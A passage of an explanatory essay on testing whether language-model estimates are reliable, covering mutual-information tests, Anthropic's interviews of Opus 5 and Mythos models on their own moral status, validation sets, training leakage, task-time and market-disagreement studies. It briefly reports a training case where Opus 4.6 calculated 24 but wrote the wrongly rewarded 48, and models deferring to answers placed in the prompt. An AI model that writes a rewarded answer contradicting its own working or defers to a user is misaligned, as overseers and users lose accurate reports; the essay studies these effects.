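In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) use this kind of influence to measure missing knowledge. They insert one of the model's own possible answers instead of an irrelevant number. The prompt gives the question, states that one answer to it is, say, 5,100, and asks the question again. They then measure how far this shifts the model's probabilities.

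Suppose a town has two legitimate population figures, 4,200 within the boundary and 5,100 with the surrounding villages, and informed people give each half the time. Hearing one of them answer 5,100 doesn't help you predict the next answer, because you already know both figures are in use. Likewise, if a model gives each figure a probability of one half because it has learned that both are in use, those probabilities should stay the same when 5,100 appears in the prompt. But if the even split reflects uncertainty about which figure is right, seeing 5,100 in the prompt provides evidence for that figure, and the model's probabilities will shift towards it.

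To measure the shift, multiply the probability of a first answer *y*₁ by the probability of a second answer *y*₂ after the first has gone into the prompt. This gives a joint distribution *Q*(*y*₁, *y*₂). Its *mutual information* measures how much the two answers depend on each other:

$$I = \sum_{y_1, y_2} Q(y_1, y_2)\,\ln \frac{Q(y_1, y_2)}{Q(y_1)\,Q(y_2)}$$

If the model starts at one half each and stays there, *I* is zero. If it repeats whichever answer it has been shown 90% of the time, then

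$$I = 0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

The semantic entropy of the original answers is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, in both cases, so entropy alone can't distinguish a question with two right answers from one the model can't answer, though this test can sometimes distinguish them.

The measure comes with a guarantee. Let *P* be the true distribution of answers, and assume that true answers to the same question are independent of one another. The distance from the model's joint distribution to the truth (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*) then splits into three parts:

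$$D(Q \,\|\, P \times P) = I + D(Q_1 \,\|\, P) + D(Q_2 \,\|\, P) \ge I$$

*Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the model's distributions for the first and second answers taken separately. None of the parts can be negative, so *I* is a lower limit on how far the model is from the truth. A large *I* means the model must be wrong somewhere, and computing it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

A small *I* does not guarantee an accurate estimate. A model that always returns the same wrong number has *I* = 0, because its answer does not change with the prompt, and all its error is in the other two terms.

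The test assumes that informed answers are independent of each other, but the wording of the prompt can break that assumption. People who have just heard one answer and are asked for another tend to avoid repeating it, so even informed answers would depend on each other. A model may also have a tendency to copy numbers from its prompt, or defer to a user who seems to know. Mathematically, this counts as distance from the truth, and in a sense it is, but the model may still have known the fact. Asking for the population of a capital city is a useful control here as well. If the model abandons its answer as readily as it does for the obscure town, the test is measuring suggestibility.

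The calculation is also hard to do in practice because it needs the model's probabilities, which many services don't provide. Estimating them from samples takes many calls for every inserted answer, and small samples tend to make the dependence look larger than it is.

### When no answer key can exist

Anthropic asks its models for the probability that they are *moral patients*, beings whose interests matter in their own right. Nobody can look up the answer, now or later, so the only possible tests of these estimates are ones that don't require knowing it.

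Anthropic had another model interview Opus 5 about 25 times on each of 41 opening questions, varying the interviewer's style, persona and follow-up questions. Opus 5's average estimate of its own moral patienthood was 41%, against 24% for Mythos 5. People conducted three further interviews in which Opus 5 could read internal documents, technical papers and a draft of the system card, and its estimates were 15–35%. Mythos 5.1 gave estimates of 25–35% under the same arrangement. In Anthropic's welfare investigation of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, the model put its probability of being conscious at 15–20% "under a variety of prompting conditions". That figure isn't directly comparable with the others because it is for consciousness, not moral patienthood.

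| Model | Quantity | Estimate | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Being conscious | 15–20% | Various prompts |
| Mythos 5 | Being a moral patient | 24% on average | Automated interviews |
| Opus 5 | Being a moral patient | 41% on average | Automated interviews |
| Opus 5 | Being a moral patient | 15–35% | Three interviews with documents |
| Mythos 5.1 | Being a moral patient | 25–35% | Three interviews with documents |

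Anthropic also measured stability. A language model rated how consistent each model's positions were between interviews, on a scale where 8 out of 10 means "essentially the same position". Opus 5 averaged 7.56 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 7.53. The models also rated how they felt about their circumstances on a seven-point scale. When interviewers pushed in a positive or a negative direction, these ratings differed by 0.58 points for Opus 5 and 0.69 for Mythos 5.1.

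These scores are impressive, but they cover the models' views on all 41 questions, and the leading-interviewer test covers ratings of sentiment. Neither measures how much the 41% estimate varies between interviews. A model could hold "essentially the same position" in every interview, that its moral status is deeply uncertain, yet give a probability of 15% in one and 60% in another.

The lower estimates in the interviews with documents look like anchoring, but the evidence is thin. Anthropic suggests that those instances may have drifted towards Mythos 5's answers because they had read that model's system card. The blogger thezvi agrees in *Claude Opus 5*, calling it "stacking the deck". But if half of Opus 5's ordinary estimates fall below 41%, three in a row will do so by chance one time in eight. The documents also contained information about how Anthropic built the model, which might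 justifiably change an estimate. Giving the model the same documents with the earlier figure removed, or replaced by 60%, would separate the effect of anchoring from the effect of that information.

The gap between 41% and 24% is harder to attribute to chance. Even if 25 interviews with each model produced estimates with a standard deviation as large as 20 points, the gap would be three times its standard error. Anthropic's explanation is that Opus 5 is more likely to treat moral patienthood as possible without conscious experience.

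A coherence test shows how much work that one premise could do. The probabilities have to satisfy

$$P(M) = P(C)\,P(M \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(M \mid \text{not } C)$$

where *M* is being a moral patient and *C* is being conscious. Suppose a model puts *C* at 20% and *M* given *C* at 95%. To reach 41% overall, it has to give about 28% to being a moral patient without consciousness. If it gives that only 5%, the total falls to 23%. So two models could agree completely about whether they are conscious and still differ by as much as Opus 5 and Mythos 5 do, because they disagree about a question in moral philosophy. Asking for all four numbers in separate conversations would show whether a model's 41% follows from its other beliefs or is only a figure it tends to write.

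The share of a model's answers that lean towards yes is an unreliable guide to the probability it would give for yes, because models are very poor at turning a probability into a frequency. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to take a certain action 1% of the time, such as using a particular variable name in code, it did so in none of 4,000 tries, when about 40 would have been right, unless the prompt supplied randomness or a procedure for producing it. The two figures can still happen to match. During training, 30% of Mythos 5.1's responses on its moral status leaned towards yes, and it later stated a probability of 25–35%.

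### How training can fix a number

A model can give the same estimate on every run because it has learned to give that answer, even if the answer is wrong. Anthropic published an example from the training of Opus 4.6, in which the model had to find the area of a triangle. The correct answer was 24, but the answer key mistakenly listed 48, so training had rewarded the model for writing 48. The model repeatedly calculated 24 but wrote 48, including as its final answer. Ten runs with similar results would look like firm knowledge, but a reader could see the problem in the working, where the final answer contradicted the calculation just above it.

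Statements about consciousness have no preceding calculation to check them against. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argues that Anthropic has in effect trained Claude to believe that it may be conscious. He quotes the company's constitution for Claude, a document that shapes the model's training and is written mainly for Claude, which states that "questions about Claude's moral status, welfare, and consciousness remain deeply uncertain". A model that has learned this in training would give a middling probability that it is conscious, whether or not it is.

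Suleyman is certain that AIs are not conscious, but the argument about training doesn't depend on that, and Anthropic accepts much of the argument. Anthropic attributes the similarity of recent models' views partly to stable documents such as the constitution, and writes that it can't yet separate the effects of a model's character, tone, awareness of being tested and welfare.

Changes over the course of training support the same conclusion. When Anthropic interviewed successive versions of Opus 5, the version that had only learned to imitate text gave much more varied answers about itself than later versions did. Some of its answers were incoherent, and it often had no settled view. Most views settled early in the later training and then barely changed. That training made the answers more consistent, but it is hard to see what evidence about consciousness it could have supplied. However,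 the early variety may never have reflected doubt, because a model that imitates text speaks in the voices of many writers who disagree, and later training selects one of those voices.

Training could also lower an estimate. The blogger thezvi regards higher estimates as a good sign, reasoning that models have plenty of grounds to report being conscious, so a model that doesn't must have been stopped from doing so. On this view, Opus 5's appeal to moral patienthood without consciousness may be a way around training that discourages claims of consciousness. If training can produce both low and high estimates, the size of an estimate doesn't show where it came from.

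In 93.9% of its responses, Mythos 5.1 included a warning that its positive answer might be due only to its training. *Section 5*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of the earlier Mythos Preview, puts the share of interviews with a warning about training and self-reports at 83%. Anthropic does not take such warnings as a sign of self-knowledge, since the training text may contain discussions of the same worry. All three instances of Mythos 5.1 that read a draft of that argument objected to it, but their objections could also come from the training text, so they can't show whether the argument is right.

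A model's answers may be consistent across interviews but not in other settings. *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?* (Korpman, 2026) examined a different behaviour, the tendency of Claude models to drift into spiritual themes when left to talk freely. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5% when two copies talked to each other and 98% when one copy talked alone. Someone who ran only the two-copy test could have got consistent results many times and wrongly concluded that the behaviour was gone. Anthropic's interviewers vary their manner, but every conversation is still recognisably an interview about the model's own situation.

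### What would be evidence of more

The made-up town test can be adapted to this question. A researcher could describe a fictional language model with the same design, training and abilities as Opus 5, made by a fictional company, and ask Opus 5 for the probability that the fictional model is a moral patient. If the answer is also about 41%, the figure is a reference-class estimate. Opus 5 would be applying what it has read about language models in general, as it might for any market town. The estimate could still be a thoughtful and useful summary of the philosophical literature, but an outsider could have written it too.

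If Opus 5 gave a different answer for the fictional model than for itself, the result would be more interesting but harder to interpret. The difference could come from some access to its own workings, or from training, since Opus 5 was trained on a constitution about Claude and none about the fictional model.

Only a developer can run the experiment that would distinguish those two possibilities. The developer would train three matched copies of a model, one with the constitution's passages on moral status as they stand, one with those passages removed, and one with them replaced by claims that consciousness in such systems is very unlikely. If the stated probability changes with the text, the text is its source. If all three copies give about the same figure, the constitution isn't responsible, though human writing about consciousness in the rest of the training data still could be.

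Stronger evidence would have to connect the report to something inside the model. Researchers could alter an internal state, without mentioning it in the prompt, and see whether the model's description of itself changes to match. If it reliably did, and didn't change when they altered unrelated states, the description would contain information about that state. This test can work for states that researchers know how to alter, such as whether a particular concept is active. Nobody knows what to alter to make a model more or less conscious, so the 41% can't be tested this way.

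## Checking estimates against measured outcomes

For quantities that people can measure, such as a town's population or the time a piece of work takes, a researcher can build a *validation set*, a small group of cases with both the model's estimate and a measured value. Consistent answers across differently worded prompts can't replace it, because a model can repeat the same mistake under every wording. A validation set can't be built for questions like whether Opus 5 is a moral patient, because no one can measure the answer.

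Even small errors matter if they follow a pattern. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, work out what happens when a researcher uses a model's answers to study how two things are related. Suppose an economist asks whether towns with a railway station are larger than towns without one, and uses a model's estimates as the populations. The difference the economist finds is

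$$\beta = \beta^* + \lambda$$

where *β*\* is the true difference and *λ* is the difference between the model's average errors for the two groups. If the model assumes that towns with stations are 20% larger, and in reality they are no larger, the economist will report a difference that doesn't exist. Every estimate could be within 20% of the truth, and every prompt could give the same figures.

Often, different prompts don't even give the same result. Ludwig and colleagues had five GPT models label financial headlines from 2019 as good, bad or neutral news for a company, using nine prompts for each model. The estimated relation between the labels and later stock returns changed in size, and sometimes in direction, depending on the model and prompt. Nothing in the labels shows which version to believe. A random sample of properly measured cases makes a correction possible. In the town example,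 the economist could look up the true populations of a random sample of the towns, estimate *λ* from them and subtract it. The headlines need a more complicated correction because the model's labels are used to explain the returns, rather than being what is explained. That correction also depends on a sample labelled by people.

### Building a validation set the model has not seen

A validation set can overstate a model's accuracy if the answers were in its training data, a problem called *training leakage*. To test for this, Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each description of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016. It completed 344 of them word for word. When they told it to ignore everything after the date of each bill, it still completed 330. With 10,000 news headlines, the same instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to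 73.

They also asked GPT-4o whether each bill had passed. It was right for 91.2% of the bills in the House and 92.5% in the Senate, and they attribute this accuracy to leakage. But only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate, so always answering "no" would have been right 92.6% and 94.0% of the time. The accuracy figures are therefore not good evidence of leakage, although the exact completions are. A validation study should always compare the model with a simple rule like this. For towns, the rule could be to give every town the regional median.

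A simplified version of their argument shows how leakage distorts a result. Let *s*_V be the share of validation cases that the model saw in training, and *s*_T the share among the cases that the researcher actually wants to estimate. If the average error is *e*_seen for the cases it saw and *e*_new for the others, then

$$\text{measured error} - \text{real error} = (s_V - s_T)(e_{\text{seen}} - e_{\text{new}})$$

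Suppose the model's training data included half of the validation towns but only a tenth of the target towns, and its average error is 5% for the included towns and 40% for the rest. The average error would then be 22.5% on the validation towns but 36.5% on the target towns.

One way to avoid this is to test a model with published weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only on cases that became public after the weights did. Confidential records also work if nobody ever released them. A third option is to draw the validation cases at random from the complete list of targets. The model may have seen some of them, but it will have seen about the same share of the rest, so *s*_V equals *s*_T and the distortion disappears. The result then applies only to that list, not to new cases.

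The first method is hard to use with town populations because they change slowly. If the last census counted 4,200 people and a new one counts 4,260, a model that memorised the old figure will look very accurate on the new one. A quantity that nobody has published before, such as the number of households in a council's internal survey, makes a better test. Random sampling has a different problem. Towns with published counts are probably better known than towns without them, so testing the model on a sample of the first group would overstate how accurate its estimates are for the second.

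When a service keeps its model private, the provider can change the model without notice, and cases that a researcher sends to the service may end up in later training data. It is therefore sensible to hold back part of the validation set for later use.

How large the set has to be depends on the question. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation *r* from *n* cases comes from

$$\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

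after converting both ends back with the tanh function. A correlation of 0.5 has an interval from 0.17 to 0.73 with 30 cases, and from 0.41 to 0.58 with 300. Finding a general tendency to overestimate takes fewer cases. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 in log10 units, which is a factor of two, 30 cases determine the average bias to within about 28%.

### Task times: steady estimates, modest accuracy

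Anthropic has tested the consistency and accuracy of Claude's estimates of how long tasks take. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long a professional would have needed for each task without AI. The estimates averaged about 1.4 hours. Tamkin and McCrory used them to calculate that current AI models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over ten years, so errors in the time estimates affect an economic forecast.

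The consistency test varied the wording of the request on 1,800 conversations. One version used the phrase "employee with appropriate skills", and another referred to a human worker competent in the field. The logarithms of the estimates correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 between wordings.

The accuracy test used 1,000 tasks from open-source software projects that tracked their work in JIRA. Each record contained a developer's estimate made beforehand and the time the work actually took. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only each task's title and description, while the developers knew the code and had seen how long similar jobs took.

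| Estimates compared with actual times | Rank correlation | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten examples with their times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Tamkin and McCrory describe Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers' at indicating which tasks take longer. That is fair for the rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the tasks. The gap is larger on the logarithmic scale, where the squared correlations show that the developers' estimates account for 45% of the variation in actual times and Claude's for 21%. One possible reason is that the developers were better at recognising extremely short and long jobs, which affect the logarithmic correlation more than the rank correlation.

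### Why long tasks look too short

Claude's estimates were also compressed, meaning they were too long for short tasks and too short for long ones. A sensible estimator with little information should compress its estimates somewhat. A "fix login error" ticket could take ten minutes or two days, so the best guess is somewhere in between.

Suppose an estimator always gives the average log time of all the tasks that would have the same description. If its estimates correlate with the actual log times *x* at *r*, then the average estimate for tasks of a given actual length is

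$$E[y \mid x] = \mu + r^2 (x - \mu)$$

where *μ* is the average log time. With *r* = 0.46, *r*² is 0.21. A task that takes ten times as long as a typical one would on average get an estimate only 1.6 times the typical time. With the developers' correlation of 0.67, it would get 2.8 times the typical time. Sorting tasks by how long they really took will therefore make even an ideal estimator look compressed if its information is poor.

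Sorting the jobs by estimate is a better test. If the jobs that Claude estimated at two hours took two hours on average, and its other estimates also matched the average outcomes, then the estimates are compressed only because Claude lacked information. If the jobs it estimated at four hours took ten hours on average, and those it estimated at half an hour took ten minutes, then its estimates are too close together even given what it knew. A correlation can't detect this, because moving every log estimate halfway toward their average leaves the correlation unchanged.

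Compression also affects comparisons between types of task. Claude's estimates average 2.0 hours for management tasks and half an hour or less for food preparation, but Tamkin and McCrory warn that the real difference may be larger. Correcting the estimates for compression requires measured times.

Newer models have shown the same weakness. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how long an expert would need for various tasks, and included example times in the prompt. One test used 500 software problems that annotators had sorted into four time bands. The models' estimates covered too narrow a range and barely separated the longer bands. On security puzzles with recorded solving times, the models ranked the puzzles roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times.

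Liu and colleagues got better results by inferring each task's difficulty from which AI models could solve it, instead of asking for a time. They then converted difficulty into human time using 170 tasks of known length. For the security puzzles, 92.3% of these predictions were within a factor of two of the recorded time. They left out puzzles that no model solved, so the method is untested on the hardest ones.

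### METR's check against human estimates

In February 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported a much higher correlation for a similar task. It wanted to know how much time seven of its technical staff saved by using Claude Code, a programming agent. GPT-5 read condensed transcripts of their sessions, including the code changes, and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. METR compared 34 of these estimates with its own staff's and found a correlation of 0.83 on a log scale. GPT-5's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and most were too long.

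METR sets its 0.83 beside Anthropic's 0.46 and 0.67, but the figures measure different things. The 34 comparison values are people's estimates, and nobody did the work without AI to find out how long it would have taken. If a judge's estimates correlate with human estimates at *r*_jh, and human estimates correlate with actual times at *r*_ht, then the judge's correlation with actual times can be anything in the range

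$$r_{jh}\,r_{ht} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{jh}^2)(1-r_{ht}^2)}$$

If the judge's estimates have a correlation of 0.83 with human estimates, and human estimates have a correlation of 0.67 with actual times, as the JIRA developers' did, then the correlation between the judge's estimates and actual times could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.97. It is 0.56 if the judge's estimates add no information about actual times beyond what the human estimates already contain.

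GPT-5 also had far more information, because it saw the finished code, while Claude saw only a description written before the work began. The tasks ranged from fixing bugs to building new projects, and such a wide range raises a correlation, as it did for the model with invented digits. With 34 cases, the 95% interval for the 0.83 correlation runs from 0.68 to 0.91, even before accounting for the small number of people who supplied the human estimates.

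Estimates can correlate highly with measured times and still all be too long, since multiplying every estimate by 2.5 leaves the log correlation unchanged. METR divides the estimated time without AI by the time people actually spent, so any overestimate by the judge inflates the calculated speed-up by the same factor. Its results ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 times faster. When METR asked several staff members how much faster they had worked, all their answers were below the corresponding calculated value. METR treats its figures as a soft upper limit, good enough to distinguish a speed-up of 10 times from one of 100. A validation study should therefore report the typical ratio of estimate to outcome alongside the correlation.

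### How much could unstable wording explain?

Claude's correlation of 0.46 with actual times might be low because its answers change with the wording. Reliability, the share of variation that comes from real differences between the questions, limits how much of the shortfall this can explain. Write an estimate as *y* = *τ* + *ε*, where *τ* stays the same across wordings and runs, and *ε* changes and has no connection with the true value *x*. Only *τ* can then contribute to the covariance with *x*, so

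$$\operatorname{corr}(y,x) = \operatorname{corr}(\tau,x)\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\tau)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}} = \operatorname{corr}(\tau,x)\sqrt{\rho} \;\le\; \sqrt{\rho}$$

where *ρ* is the reliability. The last step holds because no correlation can exceed 1. A correlation with the truth therefore can't be higher than the square root of the reliability.

If two wordings are equally noisy, the correlation between their answers equals the reliability of a single answer. The lowest correlation Anthropic reports between wordings is 0.89, and its square root, 0.94, is the highest correlation a single answer could have with the recorded times. Averaging Claude's answers over an unlimited number of wordings would therefore raise its correlation with those times only from 0.46 to 0.49 (0.46 divided by 0.94). Most of the shortfall must come from something else, such as information missing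 from the tickets, mistakes Claude repeats across wordings, or errors in the recorded times.

Errors in the recorded times also lower Claude's ceiling, but the developers' results suggest a limit on how much. Their estimates correlated with the recorded times at 0.67, which couldn't have happened if random errors had badly distorted the records. If we take 0.67 as a lower limit on the quality of the records, Claude's ceiling is still at least 0.94 × 0.67, or 0.63. This argument would fail if developers tended to record the time they had predicted, for example by writing down four hours because they had estimated four, since that would raise their correlation without making the records more accurate.

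A more serious caveat is that 0.89 and 0.46 come from different samples. The wording test used conversations about all kinds of work, while the accuracy test used short descriptions of software tasks. Software tasks may be more alike, which would lower the reliability. But sensitivity to wording could explain the whole shortfall only if the reliability were as low as 0.46², or 0.21. Asking about the same 1,000 tickets in two wordings would show whether it is close to that.

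### Thirty traders in one reply

A validation set can also test whether the spread of a model's answers reflects disagreement among people. Collodel (2026), in *Interpreting the Interpreter*, did this with European Central Bank press conferences. Gemini 2.5 Flash read each transcript and wrote a table of forecasts by 30 imaginary traders for three-month, two-year and ten-year interest rates. The traders differed in their attitude to risk, their biases and their way of reading the news.

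Collodel measured simulated disagreement as the standard deviation of the 30 forecasts, averaged over ten runs. The market measure was the gap between the corresponding rate's highest and lowest values the next day, taken from contracts whose prices reflect expected interest rates. A wide gap suggests that traders disagree, though other news can also cause one.

The rank correlation between the simulation results and the market data was 0.38 for the three-month rate, 0.53 for the two-year rate and 0.46 for the ten-year rate. For simpler measures of the text, such as its readability or the number of hedging words, the correlation was never above 0.23. The simulation covered 293 conferences from 1998 to 2026, but the correlations are based on fewer because the market data start in 2005, or 2011 for the ten-year rate.

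This spread differs from that of ten separate answers about a town because the model writes all 30 forecasts in one reply, so it can see the earlier ones when deciding how far from them to place the next. The result is closer to a description of disagreement than to a sample of independent opinions. That may be why it works better than the repeated survey answers Jang and colleagues collected. They also found that a model described public opinion better than it could imitate it person by person.

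Collodel treats variation between runs as noise. The reliability of the simulated disagreement was between 0.1 and 0.5 for one run and averaged about 0.75 for ten. The 0.75 is somewhat too high because Collodel did not subtract the noise left in the averages. Subtracting it gives a reliability of about 0.67 for ten runs and about 0.17 for one. Correlations shrink with the square root of reliability, so the correlation for the two-year rate would have been roughly 0.27 with one run, instead of 0.53. Someone who ran the simulation only once per conference might have concluded that the method hardly worked.

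Leakage is a concern because Gemini's training data probably covered the financial crisis of 2008 and the rate rises of 2022, when simulated disagreement was highest. Collodel prompted Gemini to use only information available at the time, but Ludwig and colleagues' results suggest that such instructions don't help much. Collodel therefore repeated the test on conferences held after the model's training data ended in January 2025. The correlation was 0.43 over 30 points, which looks like good evidence that the method works on new text.

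However, the 30 points are three interest rates from each of ten conferences. Both the market's movements and the simulated disagreement are generally larger for longer-term rates. A model that captured only this pattern would produce a positive correlation in the pooled data even if it couldn't distinguish between conferences. Even if the 30 points were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.08 to 0.68. The test is consistent with real skill on new transcripts but doesn't establish it.

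Another check separated the creation of the traders from their forecasts. In the main design, the model might read a confusing transcript and invent a more varied group of traders to match. Collodel had it create the traders from the date and general economic conditions alone, then gave it that fixed group and the transcript. On 30 conferences, the rank correlations between the new and original measures of disagreement were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.53 for the three rates. The new measure also matched the market about as well as the original, though the sample was too small to rule out a substantial difference.

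The choice of traders is therefore probably not the source of the result. But the model wrote all 30 forecasts in one reply after reading the transcript, so it could still have set how much the forecasts disagreed, and another experiment suggests that it does. Collodel had a second model repeatedly rewrite the prompt to improve the match with the market. The best version, which said that the traders' disagreement must reflect how ambiguous the transcript was, raised the average correlation on conferences set aside for testing from 0.47 to 0.57. Later versions with more detailed rules did worse.

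The simulated disagreement also helps explain volatility after a conference when recent volatility is taken into account. Volatility tends to persist, and its level over the three days before a conference explained 25% of the variation afterwards. Adding the simulated disagreement raised this to 38%, and its estimated effect hardly changed when Collodel allowed for the typical difference between the three rates. Controlling for earlier volatility rules out simple persistence but not leakage, because the model's training data may include what happened after the conference. Having the simulated traders forecast from the date alone, without a transcript, would show how much of the result comes from memorization.

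Adding examples to the prompt made the simulated amounts of disagreement more accurate but did not improve their ranking. When Collodel added the market's movements around the three previous conferences, the average error for the ten-year rate fell by 41%, but the ranking of conferences matched the market no better than before. The ten examples in Anthropic's test also did not improve Claude's ranking of tasks.

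Three models from different developers each reached correlations of about 0.5, and averaging their estimates gave a higher correlation than any single model. The improvement could come from the models picking up different useful information, or from averaging removing independent noise, which also raises a correlation. Collodel is therefore mistaken in arguing that the models must be picking up different information because averaging wouldn't help if they differed only by noise.

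### Seven models and no link with the market

In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) found no such connection between disagreement among models and disagreement among people. Seven models from different developers scored 1,946 earnings calls from 2024, in which managers of large US companies answer analysts' questions. Each model scored every call at temperature zero on 13 measures, including how positive, clear and specific the answers were.

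The models often disagreed. The rank correlation between two models averaged 0.52, ranging from 0.23 for a measure of specificity to 0.85 for positive tone. Agreement among the models about how calls differed accounted for only 34% of the variation in scores. To measure disagreement about a call, Boustanifar and Mansouri put the models' scores on a common scale, took the standard deviation across the seven models, and averaged it over the 13 measures.

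This disagreement predicted none of the five outcomes tested: how much analysts' next forecasts differed, how wrong those forecasts were, the gap between buying and selling prices, trading volume, and the variability of returns. The 95% interval for the first outcome implies that an increase of one standard deviation in the models' disagreement would raise how much analysts' next forecasts differ by at most about 1% of a standard deviation. However, the analysis controlled for how much analysts had disagreed before the call, which would hide any effect of companies that are always hard to understand.

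Much of the models' disagreement had causes that wouldn't apply to investors. To measure specificity, the models had to divide the number of specific terms by the total number of words, but their word counts ranged from a tenth of the true number to more than twice it. Using the true counts raised the average correlation from 0.23 to 0.47. The models also disagreed about a call in which managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model gave the call a political-risk score of 0.75 and Alibaba's model gave it zero. Both cited the discussion of tariffs, but they disagreed about what counts as political risk.

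Boustanifar and Mansouri also tested for leakage, using two models whose training data ended during 2024. If those models had memorized how share prices reacted, their scores for positive tone should have correlated less closely with the reactions for later calls. Instead, the correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.27 for DeepSeek's model and slightly for Alibaba's. For the five models whose training data ended before or after the sample, it rose by the same amount as for DeepSeek's.

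Newer models may agree with each other more. On 250 of the calls, two models from September 2026 had a correlation of 0.61 on specificity, compared with 0.37 for their predecessors from the same developers. The correlation on clarity rose only from 0.68 to 0.73.

### Why the results differ

| | Collodel | Boustanifar and Mansouri |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the spread | 30 invented traders in one reply | Seven models, each answering separately |
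| Question | What will interest rates be? | How positive, clear or specific is this text? |
| Runs | Ten at temperature 1, averaged | One at temperature 0 |
| Period | 1998 to 2026, including several crises | 2024 only |
| Outcome | Next-day movement in the rates that the traders forecast | Analysts' forecasts and trading in the company's shares |
| Link with the outcome | Correlations of 0.38 to 0.53 | None found |

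The most likely explanation is that the two spreads reflect different things. Collodel's prompt asked for diverse traders, so the spread could reflect how unclear the transcript was to the model. Each of the seven models' scores, by contrast, was an attempt at the right answer, so their spread shows how differently the models define and calculate the score. Boustanifar and Mansouri similarly distinguish their work from studies that use simulated disagreement to measure people's beliefs.

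Some outcomes also match the questions more closely than others. Traders who disagree about the two-year rate should make that rate move, but there is little reason to expect analysts' earnings forecasts to diverge when models disagree about teamwork or respect, two of the 13 measures. Averaging all 13 measures could hide a connection that exists for only one or two.

The choice of period may have raised Collodel's correlation. Markets went through long calm stretches and several crises between 2005 and 2026, so a measure that only distinguished crises from calm would still correlate fairly well. Boustanifar and Mansouri ran a harder test by comparing companies within a single year and allowing for differences between quarters and industries. Leakage could further widen the gap between the two studies' results, because most of Collodel's conferences took place before Gemini's training data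 ended, while four of the seven models in the other study had training data that ended before 2024.

Applying both methods to the same texts would show which of these differences matters. A researcher could give the model earnings calls from after its training data ended and have it forecast next quarter's earnings as 30 invented analysts. The researcher could then compare the spread of those forecasts for each call with the disagreement among real analysts. The researcher should also ask the model once, directly, how much the real analysts will disagree. If that answer is as accurate as the spread of the 30 forecasts, inventing analysts doesn't improve the prediction.

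## Asking the model how sure it is

A user can ask a model how sure it is instead of inferring its uncertainty from the scatter of its answers. A *stated range* is the interval or probability distribution the model writes in response. This can take one call instead of dozens, but the range is generated text, like the estimate, and may be just as unfounded.

### From a percentage to a full distribution

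The simplest method is to ask the model for an answer and a confidence, such as "4,200, 80% sure". This works when an answer is either right or wrong. For a quantity it is vague, because the 80% could refer to being within 10% of the truth or within a factor of two. An interval is clearer. If the model gives a 90% chance that the population is between 3,000 and 6,000, someone can check that range against a census. For more detail, the model can give quantiles, such as the values that the population has a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. It can also give a full distribution, either as a formula with its parameters or as a list of candidate answers with probabilities.

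Some evidence supports asking a model for several candidate answers. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), earlier studies found that most stated confidences are multiples of five between 80% and 100%, and that asking for several guesses with probabilities improves calibration. The prompt in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) always includes "None of the above" as a candidate, to allow for all the others being wrong.

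Words such as "likely" are a poor substitute for numbers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to convert 11 such expressions into percentages. The models' estimates for "possible" averaged about 51%, compared with 37% in studies of people, and varied more than those for any other expression. A single model can also use the same hedge inconsistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, found that when a model used the same hedge on different sets of questions, the level of agreement among its sampled answers could differ.

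### Scoring a stated range

*Coverage* is the share of true values that fall inside the stated ranges. If a model gives 90% ranges for 20 towns and 13 of them contain the true population, coverage is 65%. A model with 90% coverage in the long run would score that low only about once in 400 tries. But 20 towns are too few to show how overconfident the model is, since its long-run coverage could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

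A model could reach full coverage by answering "between 1 and 100 million" every time. The *interval score* prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For a range from *L* to *U* at confidence level 1 − *α*, on a logarithmic scale, it is

$$S = \ln\frac{U}{L} + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,d$$

where *d* is the distance in natural logs from the true value to the nearest end of the range, or zero if the value is inside. Lower scores are better. A 90% range of 3,000 to 6,000 scores 0.69 if the town has 4,200 people and 6.4 if it has 8,000. A range of 1,000 to 20,000 scores 3.0 in both cases, so the narrow range is the better choice only if it rarely misses.

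For a full distribution, the usual measure is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. If *F*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to values up to *x*, and *y* is the true value,

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\big)^2\,dx$$

The term **1**[*x* ≥ *y*] is 0 below the true value and 1 from there on, the curve a perfectly informed forecaster would draw. The score measures the gap between the two curves in the units of the quantity. If the best guess is 4,200 and the truth is 5,200, a bare guess scores 1,000, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 300 scores about 830, and one with a standard deviation of 1,000 scores about 600. If the truth were 4,200, the scores would be 0, 70 and 230.

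### Estimates worth about five data points

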